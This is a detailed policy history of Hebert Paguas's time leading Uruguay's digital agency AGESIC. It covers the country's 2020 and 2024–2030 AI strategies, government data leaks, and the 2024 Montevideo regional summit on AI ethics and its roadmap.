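# Hebert Paguas, Uruguay's AI strategy and the 2024 Montevideo ministerial summit

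## Hebert Paguas, AGESIC and the AI strategy already in place

Hebert Paguas headed AGESIC, Uruguay's agency for e-government and the information and knowledge society, from June 2020 until March 2025. AGESIC, a unit of the Presidency of the Republic, runs the digital systems that Uruguayan ministries share and drafts the country's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Uruguay's first AI strategy, already in place when Paguas arrived, applied only to public administration. By the time he left, the country had a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for 2024–2030 (the National AI Strategy) that also covered the private sector. In October 2024, Uruguay hosted a summit in Montevideo where ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean discussed the ethics of AI.

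Paguas took over AGESIC after a change of government in March 2020, when the Frente Amplio, the left-wing coalition that had governed for three consecutive terms, handed power to President Luis Lacalle Pou. José Clastornik, until then AGESIC's only executive director, left the post, and the Presidency appointed Paguas by resolution SP/140 of 18 June 2020, which is cited in AGESIC's *Resolución Nº 007/020* (2020). His documented career in public administration is short. *Agesic* (Aguirre, 2025), a history of the agency written for the United Nations Development Programme, names one other post, director general of the Presidency, which he held alongside the AGESIC job. The double role gave him direct access to the Presidency, whose backing the agency most needed, but it also meant he was running AGESIC while holding a second large job.

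Paguas's signature on AGESIC's *Resolución Nº 005/020* (2020) is no evidence that he sat on the agency's council before June 2020. The resolution takes effect from 1 May 2020, seven weeks before his appointment, but he signed it on 2 September. The May date applies to his colleague Gonzalo Sosa, whom the resolution authorised to do the job of the data protection unit's coordinator, who had moved to the Chamber of Representatives on secondment, and to receive the difference in salary. The council had decided this on 19 August, at the same meeting where it gave Paguas the task of signing its resolutions jointly with one of two officials.

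Paguas's term had ended by 6 March 2025, when the president named Daniel Mordecki executive director of AGESIC. The Frente Amplio had returned to government on 1 March. The only reason given in the resolution is the need to fill the post (Presidencia de la República, 2025).

### AGESIC's powers and their limits

Parliament created AGESIC through Article 72 of Law 17,930 of December 2005. The agency has technical autonomy but answers directly to the Presidency. An unpaid council sets its general lines of action and evaluates its performance. According to Aguirre, the council has five members: the executive director, a representative of the Presidency and three people appointed by the executive branch. The executive director also represents the agency and runs its operations. As executive director, Paguas therefore had one vote in setting AGESIC's direction and was also responsible for carrying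 it out.

Uruguay concentrates digital policy in one agency, AGESIC, while most countries in the region divide it among several institutions. AGESIC writes the strategies for digital government, cybersecurity, data and AI. It also sets technical standards and checks whether public bodies comply with them. It runs much of the digital infrastructure too, including the government's fibre-optic network, the platform public bodies use to exchange data, the gub.uy portal and, with the health ministry, the national electronic health record.

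Three technically autonomous units within this structure deal with personal data, access to public information and electronic certification. Each has a three-member executive council that includes AGESIC's executive director, and all three depend on AGESIC for their budgets. This makes coordination easy but puts the data protection regulator in an awkward position whenever AGESIC's own systems lose personal data.

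The agency's authority over the rest of the state varies by field and is strongest in cybersecurity. A law of December 2020 let AGESIC direct, regulate, inspect and audit public bodies and also private entities in critical sectors, and rules of November 2023 let it act against those that fail in their duties, according to Presidencia de la República. A decree of 20 February 2025, in the last days of the outgoing government, charged the agency with setting and directing policies, procedures and methods in its field. Elsewhere AGESIC has had to persuade public bodies, and Aguirre's interviews found persistent resistance among them. They lacked staff and money, feared that new tools would make their functions redundant, or wanted to keep their autonomy. The agency made its largest advances when a president backed them with an order. A 2013 decree obliged central government bodies to publish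 information about their procedures on the state portal, and in 2015 President Tabaré Vázquez charged AGESIC with putting all those procedures online.

No such order existed for AI when the first strategy appeared. AGESIC received an explicit legal duty to write national strategies on AI and data only in November 2023, through Article 74 of Law 20,212.

Clastornik had built most of what Paguas took over. Aguirre gives his tenure as fifteen years, and O'Reilly's *José Clastornik* gives both fourteen and fifteen. But his appointment date of 2007, which SDG Academy's *José Clastornik* also gives, makes it about thirteen years. The longer counts probably start from the agency's creation. Under Clastornik the staff grew from about 30 people in 2008 to more than 200 in the following government term. By the end of 2019 people could start every central government procedure online and complete 93%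 of them there.

### Results and setbacks under Paguas

The pandemic took up the first two years of Paguas's term. AGESIC and private companies developed the CoronavirusUY app, which gave exposure alerts and later let people book vaccinations. The agency also built systems to manage the vaccination campaign, gave officials remote access to the state network and helped Parliament hold virtual sessions. Aguirre credits the speed of this work to the technical capacity already in place, the agency's experience in digital health and its position in the Presidency.

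After the emergency, the work shifted from putting procedures online to simplifying them. A progress report by Paguas (2023), in *Desafíos y nuevas estrategias para una sociedad digital resiliente*, listed a fully digital criminal-record certificate and the first "hyperconnected" services, which combine steps from several public bodies into one procedure. All the ministries adopted the gub.uy portal. By 2024 the state had eliminated 14% of the central government procedures that existed in 2015, though 11% were already gone by 2019. Uruguay ranked first in Latin America and the Caribbean and 24th in the world in the 2024 United Nations e-government index.

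AI was a small part of Paguas's own presentations of this work. In *Estrategia Covid-19 y Política Digital Uruguay* (September 2021), Paguas summarised a national digital agenda of 12 objectives and 53 targets, and covered ethics, privacy and non-discrimination under the heading of data. *Digital transformation in Uruguay*, a later set of slides by Paguas, mentioned that the country ranked first in Latin America in an index of governments' readiness for AI. The five priorities it listed for 2025 were simpler services, digital inclusion, security and trust, proactive management, and government as a platform for the public and private sectors. These slides suggest that Paguas focused more on managing digital services than on promoting AI policy, though slides are limited evidence of an official's views.

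AGESIC also had a public failure in security and trust on 7 November 2024, a month after the Montevideo summit, when a fault brought down government websites on the gub.uy domain and people could not complete procedures online. Paguas told the television news programme Subrayado that no information had been lost and that the data were secure. The failure showed a risk of the consolidation AGESIC had pursued for a decade, since one fault could now interrupt many institutions' services at once.

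A more serious incident followed three months later. On 11 February 2025 Telenoche, another television news programme, reported that a group of cybercriminals had leaked a database with information on more than 500,000 Uruguayans and offered it for sale. The cybersecurity company Birmingham Cyber Arms had warned of the leak on X. The attackers claimed to have 574,600 records, including 404,568 email addresses and 87,238 telephone numbers, according to Prensa Latina's *Uruguayan government investigates dimensions of cyber-attack* (2025).

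Paguas responded the next day. He confirmed that AGESIC had detected a leak in the database of its citizen service, which handles people's contacts with the state, and that the data included telephone numbers and email addresses. AGESIC began a forensic analysis and cut internet access to the part of the system that stores and processes the data. Paguas did not confirm the size of the leak, and the figure of more than half a million comes from the attackers. The common description of "half a million Uruguayans" is even less certain, because the figure counts records and one person may appear in several of them.

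AGESIC had both money and authority for cybersecurity. The United Nations Development Programme (PNUD in Spanish) describes a programme approved in 2019 and run by AGESIC, with an $8 million loan from the Inter-American Development Bank and $2 million from Uruguay. Reported attacks on the state still rose from 4,968 in 2023 to 14,264 in 2024, according to Telenoche. Part of that rise may reflect better detection, because AGESIC had introduced tools to find incidents earlier and automate the first response.

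Another leak came to light after Paguas had left. Prensa Latina's *Cybercriminals attack Uruguay again* (2025) attributed to AGESIC a leak on 25 June 2025 of the names, mobile numbers and Covid-19 vaccination data of 1.6 million people, again citing Birmingham Cyber Arms. Vaccination data, which the agency had taken on during the pandemic, are far more sensitive than a list of email addresses.

### The 2020 strategy

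Uruguay approved its first AI strategy, the AI Strategy for Digital Government (the 2020 strategy), in 2020, according to the government's own history of its AI policy. The strategy is often dated 2019, the year work on it began, and Aguirre lists it among the products of 2015–2019. The text of Gobierno de Uruguay's *Estrategia de IA para el Gobierno Digital* fits a 2019 draft. It treats the government's digital plans for the period up to 2020 as current, mentions an international working group formed from 2019, and describes a national roadmap for data science as forthcoming.

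AGESIC's staff therefore drafted the strategy under Clastornik, before Paguas took office. The year of approval alone doesn't establish whether the strategy was approved before or after his appointment on 18 June, but he inherited its content in either case.

The drafters were AGESIC professionals from technology, law, sociology, medicine and other fields. They started from five aims that Uruguay had agreed in 2018 with the other members of the Digital 9, a group of digitally advanced governments. Those aims were to measure the effects of AI, be open about when governments use it, explain automated decisions and let people challenge them, share code and training data where possible, and train officials. The drafters then studied Canada and Italy and talked to the experts who had worked on AI policy there.

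Uruguay followed Canada and Italy, which had concentrated on better public services, rather than the United States, Finland and France, which had written strategies for AI in the whole country. Its 2020 strategy therefore applies only to public administration. This scope was practical because AGESIC already set standards for public bodies and ran many of their systems, so it could hope to put its own principles into effect. But the strategy set no rules for a bank that scores borrowers by algorithm or an employer that uses one to filter job applicants, however much those systems affected people.

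Nine principles make up the core of the text:

- **Purpose:** AI should complement human abilities and improve people's lives.
- **General interest:** state systems should promote inclusion and equity, and developers should reduce unwanted bias in data and models.
- **Human rights:** every system must respect rights, individual freedoms and diversity.
- **Transparency:** public bodies should disclose which processes use AI and make available the algorithms, training data and tests.
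- **Responsibility:** each system needs an identifiable person or body that answers for its actions.
- **Ethics:** human beings must resolve any ethical dilemma that a system raises.
- **Added value:** public bodies should use AI only where it improves a process.
- **Privacy by design:** developers must consider privacy from the start and follow data protection law.
- **Security:** systems must meet the basic principles of information security from the design stage.

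The transparency principle is the most demanding. Read literally, it would rule out many commercial products, whose makers do not publish their training data. It also conflicts with privacy when a model's training data contain medical or tax records, which a public body cannot simply release. The strategy requires transparency in compliance with existing law, so officials have to balance the two in each case.

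The strategy applies its principles through four pillars: governance, skills development, responsible use, and digital citizenship. Under governance, AGESIC was to map the people and institutions working on AI and define who decides what. It was also to create criteria for choosing projects, a model for measuring public bodies' maturity in using AI, and an observatory to track results. Under skills development, it was to train staff in every central administration body, with no deadline set. The strategy also called for people with humanities backgrounds to join technical teams, so that systems would work better for their users.

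During Paguas's term, AGESIC carried out at least one of these plans by setting up an Observatory of AI in the State, which collects examples of AI use in public bodies and prepares guidance on responsible use. This is evidence of continuity across a change of governing party, but it does not show how much Paguas was personally involved.

### UNESCO and CAF

The 2020 strategy predates the international text that would later matter most in the region. UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the UNESCO Recommendation) in November 2021. UNESCO's member states agreed to it as a common standard, though it is not a treaty and carries no penalties. Both texts emphasise human rights, transparency and responsibility, and the UNESCO Recommendation rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass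 surveillance. It covers much more than the Uruguayan strategy, including policy advice on education, work, culture, gender equality and the environment, and it addresses private companies as well as governments.

CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, is a multilateral lender owned mainly by states in the region. The initials come from its original name, Corporación Andina de Fomento (Andean Development Corporation). It lends to governments and companies and pays for technical assistance. It supported both the National AI Strategy and the regional summits on AI ethics.

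## Writing a national AI strategy under a legal mandate

AGESIC began revising the 2020 strategy in June 2023, five months before parliament made a national AI strategy a legal duty. The agency divided the work into five stages: diagnosis, proposals, drafting, public consultation and approval. It followed the participation standards of the Open Government Partnership, an alliance of governments and civil society organisations. CAF and UNESCO gave technical help, according to the resulting strategy, AGESIC's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024-2030*.

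Javier Barreiro told a meeting of experts on 30 June 2023 that AGESIC had discussed a wider scope for the 2020 strategy but kept it to public administration because of the agency's limited powers and the complexity of the task. Barreiro had promoted that strategy as AGESIC's technology director and later moved to a software company. He wanted the new strategy to go further, but warned that AGESIC would first have to examine its powers and functions, according to AGESIC's report of the experts' meeting (2023).

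### What Article 74 ordered

Parliament dealt with part of Barreiro's problem on 6 November 2023 through Article 74 of Law 20,212, which required AGESIC to design and develop a national AI strategy for the public and private sectors, based on international standards. The strategy had to fit with a national data strategy and include the principles of the 2008 data protection law. A later decree on Article 75 lists the other principles that apply in this field: equity, non-discrimination, responsibility, accountability, transparency, auditing and safe innovation, with respect for human dignity, democracy and the republican form of government (Presidencia de Uruguay, 2025).

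Article 74 is a mandate to plan and does not appear to make AGESIC a regulator of AI. The decree describes AI regulation as a future possibility, for which Article 74 supplies three guiding criteria: ethical development, human rights and technological innovation. The National AI Strategy also calls for giving public bodies new or adapted powers to supervise, enforce and handle complaints, which would be unnecessary if AGESIC already had them. In cybersecurity, by contrast, AGESIC could already audit private entities in critical sectors.

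The data protection unit did have one binding power over automated decisions. An October 2022 law allowed it to set criteria and procedures for certain automated processing of personal data, in both public bodies and private companies.

According to AGESIC's *Inteligencia Artificial y Datos*, the agency also used Article 74 to create the Strategic Committee, and coordinated both the AI and the data strategy with it. The committee represents only the public sector. This made sense for a body that had to get ministries to agree, but it fits poorly with the AI strategy's tenth principle, that companies, universities and civil society should take part in governing AI.

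### Diagnosis and dialogue

For the diagnosis, AGESIC applied the RAM, UNESCO's method for assessing how prepared a country is to follow the UNESCO Recommendation. It also used a CAF tool for examining whether a country's institutions can govern, carry out and sustain an AI policy, and compared Uruguay's position with practice elsewhere. Work on the RAM began in 2023, but the final report came out only in October 2024, so people who commented on the draft strategy when the consultation opened in September did not yet have the published diagnosis.

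Paguas helped open the first dialogue meeting on 28 June 2023, with María Isabel Mejía of CAF and Eleonora Lamm of UNESCO. The introduction to AGESIC's *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"* (2023) names him but does not give his remarks. He is not on the list of AGESIC staff who joined the discussions, nor on the list for the experts' meeting two days later. Virginia Pardo, head of the agency's knowledge society department, and Maximiliano Maneiro, deputy head of technology, spoke for the agency there. Pardo argued for a balance between regulating AI and restricting it, and suggested watching the European Union's rules, which were still in progress. The records suggest that Paguas publicly supported the process and left the discussion of its content to his staff, but they cannot show what he decided inside the agency.

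AGESIC held seven dialogue meetings with more than 300 people from over 40 state institutions, 45 private organisations, 11 civil society organisations and the universities. One meeting was for public officials who work with AI, another was for the arts and audiovisual sector, and a third was organised with Mujeres IT, a group of women in technology. AGESIC also held discussion groups with children and adolescents.

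The strategy lists a broad range of participants, from Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to authors' societies, translators and comic-book artists. The list does not include PIT-CNT, Uruguay's trade union confederation, although one of the strategy's twelve lines of action deals with employment. AGESIC left discussion of employment for later and proposed that business chambers and workers' organisations work on it together.

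Participants at the first meeting began with the weaknesses of the 2020 strategy, and several wanted firmer commitments:

- Ana Tuduri of Data Uruguay, a civil society organisation, wanted measurable objectives, a responsible body for every measure and open information about funding.
- María Inés Fariello of the Universidad de la República also asked for funding and named bodies, and for audits of algorithms.
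- Adrián Rosso of the national employment and training institute found the text too general and wanted specific targets.
- María Eugenia Corti of Montevideo's departmental government wanted a shorter document that set obligations for public bodies.

Gonzalo Arzúa of the state social security bank, by contrast, wanted a less rigid strategy that institutions could change as opportunities arose and that would help them carry out projects.

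Opinion on regulation was also divided. Agustina Pérez Comenale, a lawyer who advises software companies, thought it should extend beyond the public sector, but wanted better protection of intellectual property before companies had to open up their algorithms. Juan Pablo Pignataro of ANTEL, the state telecommunications company, objected to limits that would put a public company at a disadvantage against private competitors. Pignataro preferred something close to the European approach, which judges a system's risk by what people use it for.

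### The report to parliament and the public consultation

AGESIC sent parliament its recommendations on regulating AI in June 2024. Other public bodies helped prepare the report, and academics and civil society contributed. It covers three themes: institutions and governance; ethics, human rights and democracy; and responsible innovation. Three months after sending the report, AGESIC showed the public a draft strategy. Regulation then became the strategy's longest line of action, with 12 items.

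AGESIC's staff had meanwhile sorted the proposals from the meetings, checked their feasibility with the institutions that would have to carry them out, and written a first draft. Those institutions could therefore object to a proposal before the public saw it.

The public consultation ran from 16 September to 21 October 2024 on the government's online participation platform. It drew 28 proposals from 17 contributors: six private organisations, six individuals, four civil society organisations and one multilateral body. AGESIC broke these down into 78 contributions and adopted 63% of them (about 49) wholly or in part. It intended to use others in the implementation plan.

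The 63% figure is weak evidence of influence. AGESIC counted full and partial adoption together, and gave a corrected term the same weight as a request to prohibit a technology. The total also depends on how AGESIC divided the 28 proposals. The percentage doesn't show whether companies or civil society groups had more success. The strategy's structure was already in place by September 2024, so the earlier meetings, which far more people attended, probably offered a better chance to change it.

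Participants in the Mujeres IT meeting asked for periodic updates and for people to still be able to deal with a human being, according to AGESIC's report of that meeting (2023). The final text provides for a mid-term review and for alternative service channels alongside automated ones. It does not include a quality seal for the ethical use of AI and data, although that idea had support at two meetings. Barreiro had suggested such a seal, which could help Uruguayan companies compete abroad, and Vera Babat of the software company Abstracta had proposed a national seal backed by audits. Pignataro had supported the idea provided that complying with it did not hold back innovation.

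### The principles and the plan of action

The National AI Strategy has ten principles:

1. Human well-being and sustainable development
2. Stronger democracy
3. Dignity and human rights
4. Equity and non-discrimination
5. Protection of personal data
6. Transparency and explainability
7. Responsibility and accountability
8. Reliability and security
9. Responsible and safe innovation
10. Participation of all interested parties

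AGESIC drew them from the UNESCO Recommendation and from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recommendation on AI, which Uruguay joined in 2024. It also took account of the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on the subject, which Uruguay had followed as an observer.

The strategy uses the OECD's definition of an AI system: a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition is broad enough to cover both a chatbot and a bank's credit-scoring model.

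The plan of action has three axes and twelve lines, which contain 70 actions.

| Axis | Lines of action | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Institutions; regulatory frameworks; international coordination | 20 |
| Capacities for AI | Infrastructure; data; cybersecurity; talent | 18 |
| Sustainable development | Economic sectors; research and innovation; AI and society; public administration; employment | 32 |

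The clearest difference from the 2020 strategy is the wider scope, which includes private companies, jobs, intellectual property, disinformation and the use of AI with neurotechnology.

The new strategy, however, requires less transparency from the state. The 2020 text called for public bodies to release algorithms, training data and tests, while the 2024 principle requires information suited to the context and balanced against other rights, enough for people to understand a result and challenge it. Public bodies must still follow the law on access to information, and AGESIC encourages them to use open models. The change reduces the earlier text's conflicts with privacy and commercial software, but it gives outside researchers less to inspect. The 2024 list also omits the 2020 principle that public bodies should use AI only where it improves a process.

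The requirement for human oversight is stricter. Whenever an AI system makes or supports a decision, the people responsible must supervise its results. AGESIC warns that automation bias, the human tendency to trust a machine even when it is wrong, can make this supervision a formality.

Infrastructure is a harder problem for a country of Uruguay's size. Aiala Rosá, who led the language-processing group at the Universidad de la República, told the experts' meeting that a lack of equipment and resources made development difficult. She wanted the country to have more control over its tools. The national supercomputing centre has 2,240 processor cores and 100,352 graphics cores. Each graphics card contains thousands of graphics cores, so the centre has a few dozen cards at most. AGESIC proposed an infrastructure plan, shared AI platforms for state bodies and agreements for access to computing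 centres abroad, but acknowledged that the size of the economy and the national budget made investment a major challenge.

The AI strategy relies on the companion National Data Strategy to supply better public data and training sets that reflect Uruguay's culture and institutions. According to AGESIC's *Estrategia Nacional de Datos del Uruguay 2030*, more than 120 people contributed to the data strategy, which has seven principles and three axes: data governance, capacities and infrastructure, and national development.

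### Regulation, bans, audits and purchasing

AGESIC chose a risk-based approach to regulation, in which rules become stricter as the possible harm from a use increases. It would first look for gaps in existing law and then promote binding rules, voluntary standards or both. Requirements would vary with the layer of technology and each actor's role, so the developer of a general model and a hospital that uses it would have different duties. Sectors such as health, education, insurance and finance could have their own rules.

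The strategy's strongest proposal is to decide which uses of AI Uruguayan society finds unacceptable and consider bans or moratoria on them. AGESIC named no such uses, not even social scoring and mass surveillance, which the UNESCO Recommendation rejects, and it made the decision depend on national consensus. On public security, where mass surveillance would be most likely to arise, the strategy calls only for balancing innovation with civil and political rights.

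AGESIC proposed methods for auditing systems where regulation requires it and for checking quality in both sectors, but the strategy itself does not require anyone to be audited.

AGESIC proposed a policy that would build ethical, responsible and safe use into the state's purchases of AI. A ministry can write conditions on data, testing and access into a contract without waiting for parliament to pass an AI law, and a supplier has to accept them to win the contract. The policy would also address Corti's concern about outside companies' use of public bodies' data, but it would not cover systems that companies use on their own customers.

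### Regulatory sandboxes under Article 75

Article 75 of the same law promotes controlled test environments, often called regulatory sandboxes, where organisations can try out a new technology for a limited time under official supervision. Pérez Comenale had suggested something similar in June 2023. The law left AGESIC to propose the detailed rules. The government issued them on 2 December 2025, more than two years later and after Paguas had left.

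The decree created a technical committee chaired by AGESIC, with one representative each from AGESIC, the data protection unit, the industry ministry and the national research and innovation agency. A public body can propose a sandbox. A company, university or civil society group can also apply, in which case the committee seeks the backing of the public body responsible for the field. The committee has 60 working days to assess the proposal, and can take 30 more. AGESIC can approve it only if the committee's report is favourable and the responsible body has granted any regulatory exceptions the test needs. No sandbox may last more than two years.

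Applicants must estimate the harm their project could cause and explain how they would compensate people for it. They must also submit an impact assessment where data protection rules require one. Projects are public unless an exception in the law on access to information applies.

Presidencia de Uruguay does not allow sandbox exceptions that breach a law or the constitution, so a public body can relax only the requirements that existing law lets it relax. A sandbox might help a company held back by a ministry's licensing procedure, but if the obstacle were the data protection law itself, parliament would still need to change it.

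### A strategy without new obligations

AGESIC worded much of the strategy as duties. Companies must respect human rights, carry out due diligence and provide remedies when they cause harm. But the section on principles opens with a clause stating that the principles create no new legal obligations. Under these principles, a bank that scores borrowers by algorithm should supervise the results and tell people that it uses AI, but a customer could enforce this only if a law, such as the data protection law, already required it.

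There are good reasons for this choice. Article 74 required a strategy, and an agency cannot use a policy document to impose duties that need a law. Existing law already regulates some uses of AI, especially those involving personal data. Flexibility is also useful when the technology changes this fast. Gastón Milano, technology manager at the software company Genexus, told the experts' meeting that whatever they wrote about 2030 would surely be wrong.

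These reasons are much less convincing for the missing timetable. None of the 70 actions has a deadline, a budget or a named institution in charge. AGESIC left deadlines, responsible institutions, targets and indicators to the implementation plan, although it could have set at least its own tasks without a new law. The OECD lists AGESIC as responsible for carrying out the strategy and gives budget information as "Not available". Some actions also overlap, which makes it harder to see who would be accountable. For example, two lines call for the same adaptation of the cybersecurity framework to AI.

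Tuduri, Fariello and Rosso had asked for these details when they discussed the 2020 strategy, and their objections also apply to its successor. AGESIC's answer was the promised plan and a public monitoring tool on which the lead institutions would report every six months. In June 2023, Barreiro had named governance as the unfinished part of the 2020 strategy and deadlines as the greatest challenge. The first action in the new strategy is to define and set up a governance model.

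The election made the postponement riskier. The consultation closed six days before the general election of 27 October 2024, and the Strategic Committee approved the strategy in November. Yamandú Orsi of the Frente Amplio won the presidential run-off on 24 November. Tuduri had asked for an AI policy that would not depend on each government's approach. But the outgoing administration had only a few months left to assign the work, and its successor was likely to choose the deadlines and lead institutions.

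## Agreeing a regional declaration in Montevideo

AGESIC hosted the second ministerial summit on the ethics of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean on 3 and 4 October 2024, while the public consultation on Uruguay's own strategy was still open. The summit continued a process that CAF and UNESCO had started in May 2022, when they signed a letter of intent to put the UNESCO Recommendation into practice in the region. According to CAF (2022), they also pledged to create a regional AI ethics council of national and local governments to develop methods, guidelines and training.

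### From Santiago to Cartagena

The first summit took place in Santiago, Chile, on 23 and 24 October 2023. In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), the ministers and senior officials there approved a Working Group "with a view to" setting up the council, and chose Chile to lead it. Each country promised to name a focal point, an official to deal with the group. The only task with a deadline was a meeting, which Chile was to call in the first half of 2024.

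Most of the Santiago text consists of principles, but the signatories also agreed to begin analysing whether they needed new laws on AI. They made it a priority to monitor AI's effects on workers and consider how to protect them. They also wanted to coordinate positions on the future of AI, because developing countries had been absent from global technology bodies or poorly represented in them.

Chile was soon helping to run a second regional group on AI, under eLAC, the digital agenda that governments negotiate through the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish). Chile's science ministry and its National Center for Artificial Intelligence were among the coordinators, according to CEPAL's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). The eLAC group was a forum for technical debate on how to design AI policy, a role that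 overlapped with the one intended for the Santiago group.

Colombia then held its own summit in Cartagena on 8 and 9 August 2024. Seventeen countries, including Argentina and Uruguay, signed the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias para la gobernanza* (2024). They promised to exchange good practice on AI education, public services and general-purpose models in Spanish and Portuguese. They also wanted to influence the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement due the following month. They treated Montevideo as the place to combine these efforts, and referred to a regional roadmap already in preparation. CAF (2024) named AGESIC, UNESCO and itself as promoters of that work, so the Uruguayan agency was involved well before Uruguay took the chair.

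With so many governments involved, they could disagree even on small matters. Cuba entered a reservation to the paragraph of the Cartagena declaration that thanked international organisations for their support, because some of them did not represent every country in the region.

### Two days in Montevideo

AGESIC, UNESCO and CAF organised the October summit together. According to the programme, CAF's *Second Ministerial Summit on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2024), the ministers met on the second morning, and the first day and second afternoon were for panels and talks. Countries had an hour and three-quarters to present their progress and priorities. The organisers allowed 40 minutes for the Regional Roadmap and 15 for approving the declaration and agreeing where to hold the next summit. The Regional Roadmap is dated 2 October, the day before the summit opened, so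 governments had probably settled most of the content beforehand.

The panels covered policy design, regulation, jobs and climate change. Carolina Aguerre of the Catholic University of Uruguay was to present the country's RAM report, one of 18 such assessments under way in the region, according to UNESCO (2024). Álvaro Soto, director of the Chilean AI centre, was to speak about building a large language model for Latin America.

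Companies had a prominent place on the programme. Nvidia took part in one private-sector panel, and Microsoft, Telefónica, Salesforce, Lenovo and the mobile industry association GSMA formed another. Members of the second panel called for a joint effort to train people for digital jobs and offered their existing training platforms and tools. This was practical help for governments with little money, although a company's training can also steer people towards its products. The panel on work included the International Labour Organization and OpenAI, but no trade union.

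The final declaration doesn't list the countries that took part, so exactly which ones did is hard to establish. The OECD names 15: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. Its wording is "countries include", so the list may be incomplete. Telefónica's *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit* says more than 20 countries took part. That count could include governments from outside the region, since the programme had a speaker from the US State Department.

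Argentina is missing from the OECD list. The programme listed César Gazzo Huck, Argentina's undersecretary for information technologies, on a first-day panel about the RAM, so Argentina planned to take part in the summit. This does not show that he attended or that Argentina approved the declaration the next day. The same is true of Guyana, which had an education ministry official listed for the panel about work. Costa Rica, Guatemala and Suriname had also joined at Cartagena and are absent from the OECD list, while El Salvador, Jamaica and Mexico appear only for Montevideo.

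### Paguas's part and his public statements

The programme listed Paguas five times. He was to help open both the summit and the ministers' meeting, help close the ministers' meeting before a press conference, and give closing remarks on the second day. He was also on the panel about good practice in designing public policy, with Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, and officials from Honduras, the Dominican Republic and the Organization of American States. The moderator was Virginia Pardo, who had argued AGESIC's case in the 2023 strategy discussions.

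Very little of what Paguas said about regional AI governance is on record. Telefónica's account of the summit does not quote him, and UNESCO's covers only the companies' panel. His clearest earlier statement comes from a November 2022 conference on digital policy in Montevideo, and is recorded only as a paraphrase in ECLAC's *Report of the Eighth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2023). Paguas told the opening session that work had begun in earnest on AI and other emerging technologies, with a focus on the private sector. The aim was to make services in the region simpler and faster while keeping people at the centre. He added that Uruguay remained committed to the region, citing progress on cross-border digital signatures.

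These remarks fit the interest in digital services that runs through his presentations. They include nothing about common rules for AI or Latin America's voice in global negotiations. Paguas also joined the conference's closing panel on international cooperation, where a panellist warned that the greatest mistake would be for each country to make its plan alone. ECLAC summarised the seven panellists' remarks together, so the warning may not have been his.

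A month after the 2024 summit, governments met in Santiago to discuss a new regional digital agenda. MercoPress' *ECLAC convention agrees on need to deepen regional cooperation in digital transformation* (2024) quoted Pardo speaking for Uruguay. Paguas was clearly the public face of the Montevideo summit, but there is no comparable evidence that he shaped the text. The governments credited their focal points with contributing to the Regional Roadmap and thanked AGESIC as an institution for organising the event.

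### What the ministers resolved

The *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), or Montevideo Declaration, contains eight resolutions, some of which mostly express thanks. It is separate from the declaration on AI that researchers issued in Montevideo on 10 March 2023, which the Santiago text cites in its footnotes.

The governments approved the Regional Roadmap, which gave them a list of things to produce. They had not set such a list at Santiago. They also made the Working Group a permanent forum with regular meetings. The group was to coordinate the work, propose revisions and write its own terms of reference, which it still needed a year after its creation.

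The ministers decided to hold the summit every year to check progress and update the plan. This created political pressure, but they missed the first date, and the third summit, in Santo Domingo, did not take place until June 2026.

UNESCO and CAF had offered to serve as the Working Group's technical secretariat and to provide technical and financial help. The governments welcomed the offer in a resolution that did not specify how much money the two would provide. The arrangement saved the governments the cost of a new institution, but it made the work depend on two organisations with their own priorities.

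The chair of the Working Group passed from Chile to Uruguay, which also had to settle the procedures for carrying out the Regional Roadmap. The resolution sets no length for Uruguay's term, and Presidencia de Uruguay still described the country as chair during preparations for the Santo Domingo summit. The chair belonged to Uruguay rather than to Paguas personally, and he left AGESIC about five months into a plan meant to take twelve.

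### The Regional Roadmap

The *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) has five areas and 11 products.

| Area | Products |
|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | A map of AI rules and institutions in the region; a method for designing regulation and supervising compliance; a working subgroup on disinformation |
| Talent and the future of work | A framework for AI literacy; workshops for government leaders |
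| Protection of vulnerable groups | Exchanges on women in AI and a guide to including gender in policy; a study of racism and discrimination in public security |
| Environment, sustainability and climate change | A guide to using AI for disaster resilience and environmental protection; a study of AI's environmental risks |
| Infrastructure | A study of demand for high-performance computing; recommendations on governing the data used to train algorithms |

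The governments and the Working Group were to lead the whole plan, and no product has a named lead country. Interested countries were to join subgroups for each area. The summit programme set aside time to form these subgroups, so some governments may have taken on particular tasks there. Each subgroup then had to agree a timetable, intermediate milestones and a list of participants.

The general deadline was 12 months away, in October 2025, unless the countries agreed otherwise. Only the recommendations on training data had longer from the start, with no set date. The Working Group was to review progress every six months and report to the next summit.

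The region has few computing centres, and the governments wanted enough capacity to process large amounts of data and build systems for local needs. At Santiago they had already supported sharing computing resources. The Regional Roadmap planned a study of computing demand, due within a year. The subgroup would estimate current and potential demand, identify existing regional projects, work out what countries would need in order to share computing centres, and compare ways of paying for them. UNESCO and CAF would support the work, and the Working Group would present the result to ministers. Buying or sharing any machines would require another decision and money that the Roadmap does not provide.

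This is still a sensible place to start. A shared centre is more realistic for a small country such as Uruguay than a large one of its own, and a study could show whether enough countries would use it.

Nine of the 11 products would result in a study, guide, method or similar document. The exceptions are the disinformation subgroup and the workshops for leaders. This is partly because the countries chose products based on feasibility, available technical help and timing, and a document is easier to finish in a year than a training programme for millions of workers.

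The products match the problems least well on work. The Regional Roadmap cites an OECD finding that automation could replace more than 25% of jobs in the region, compared with an average of 14% across OECD members. That research dates from 2020, before generative AI came into wide use, and leaves out any jobs AI might create. But even a much lower figure would justify monitoring workers, which governments had called a priority at Santiago. The two products deal instead with AI literacy and training officials.

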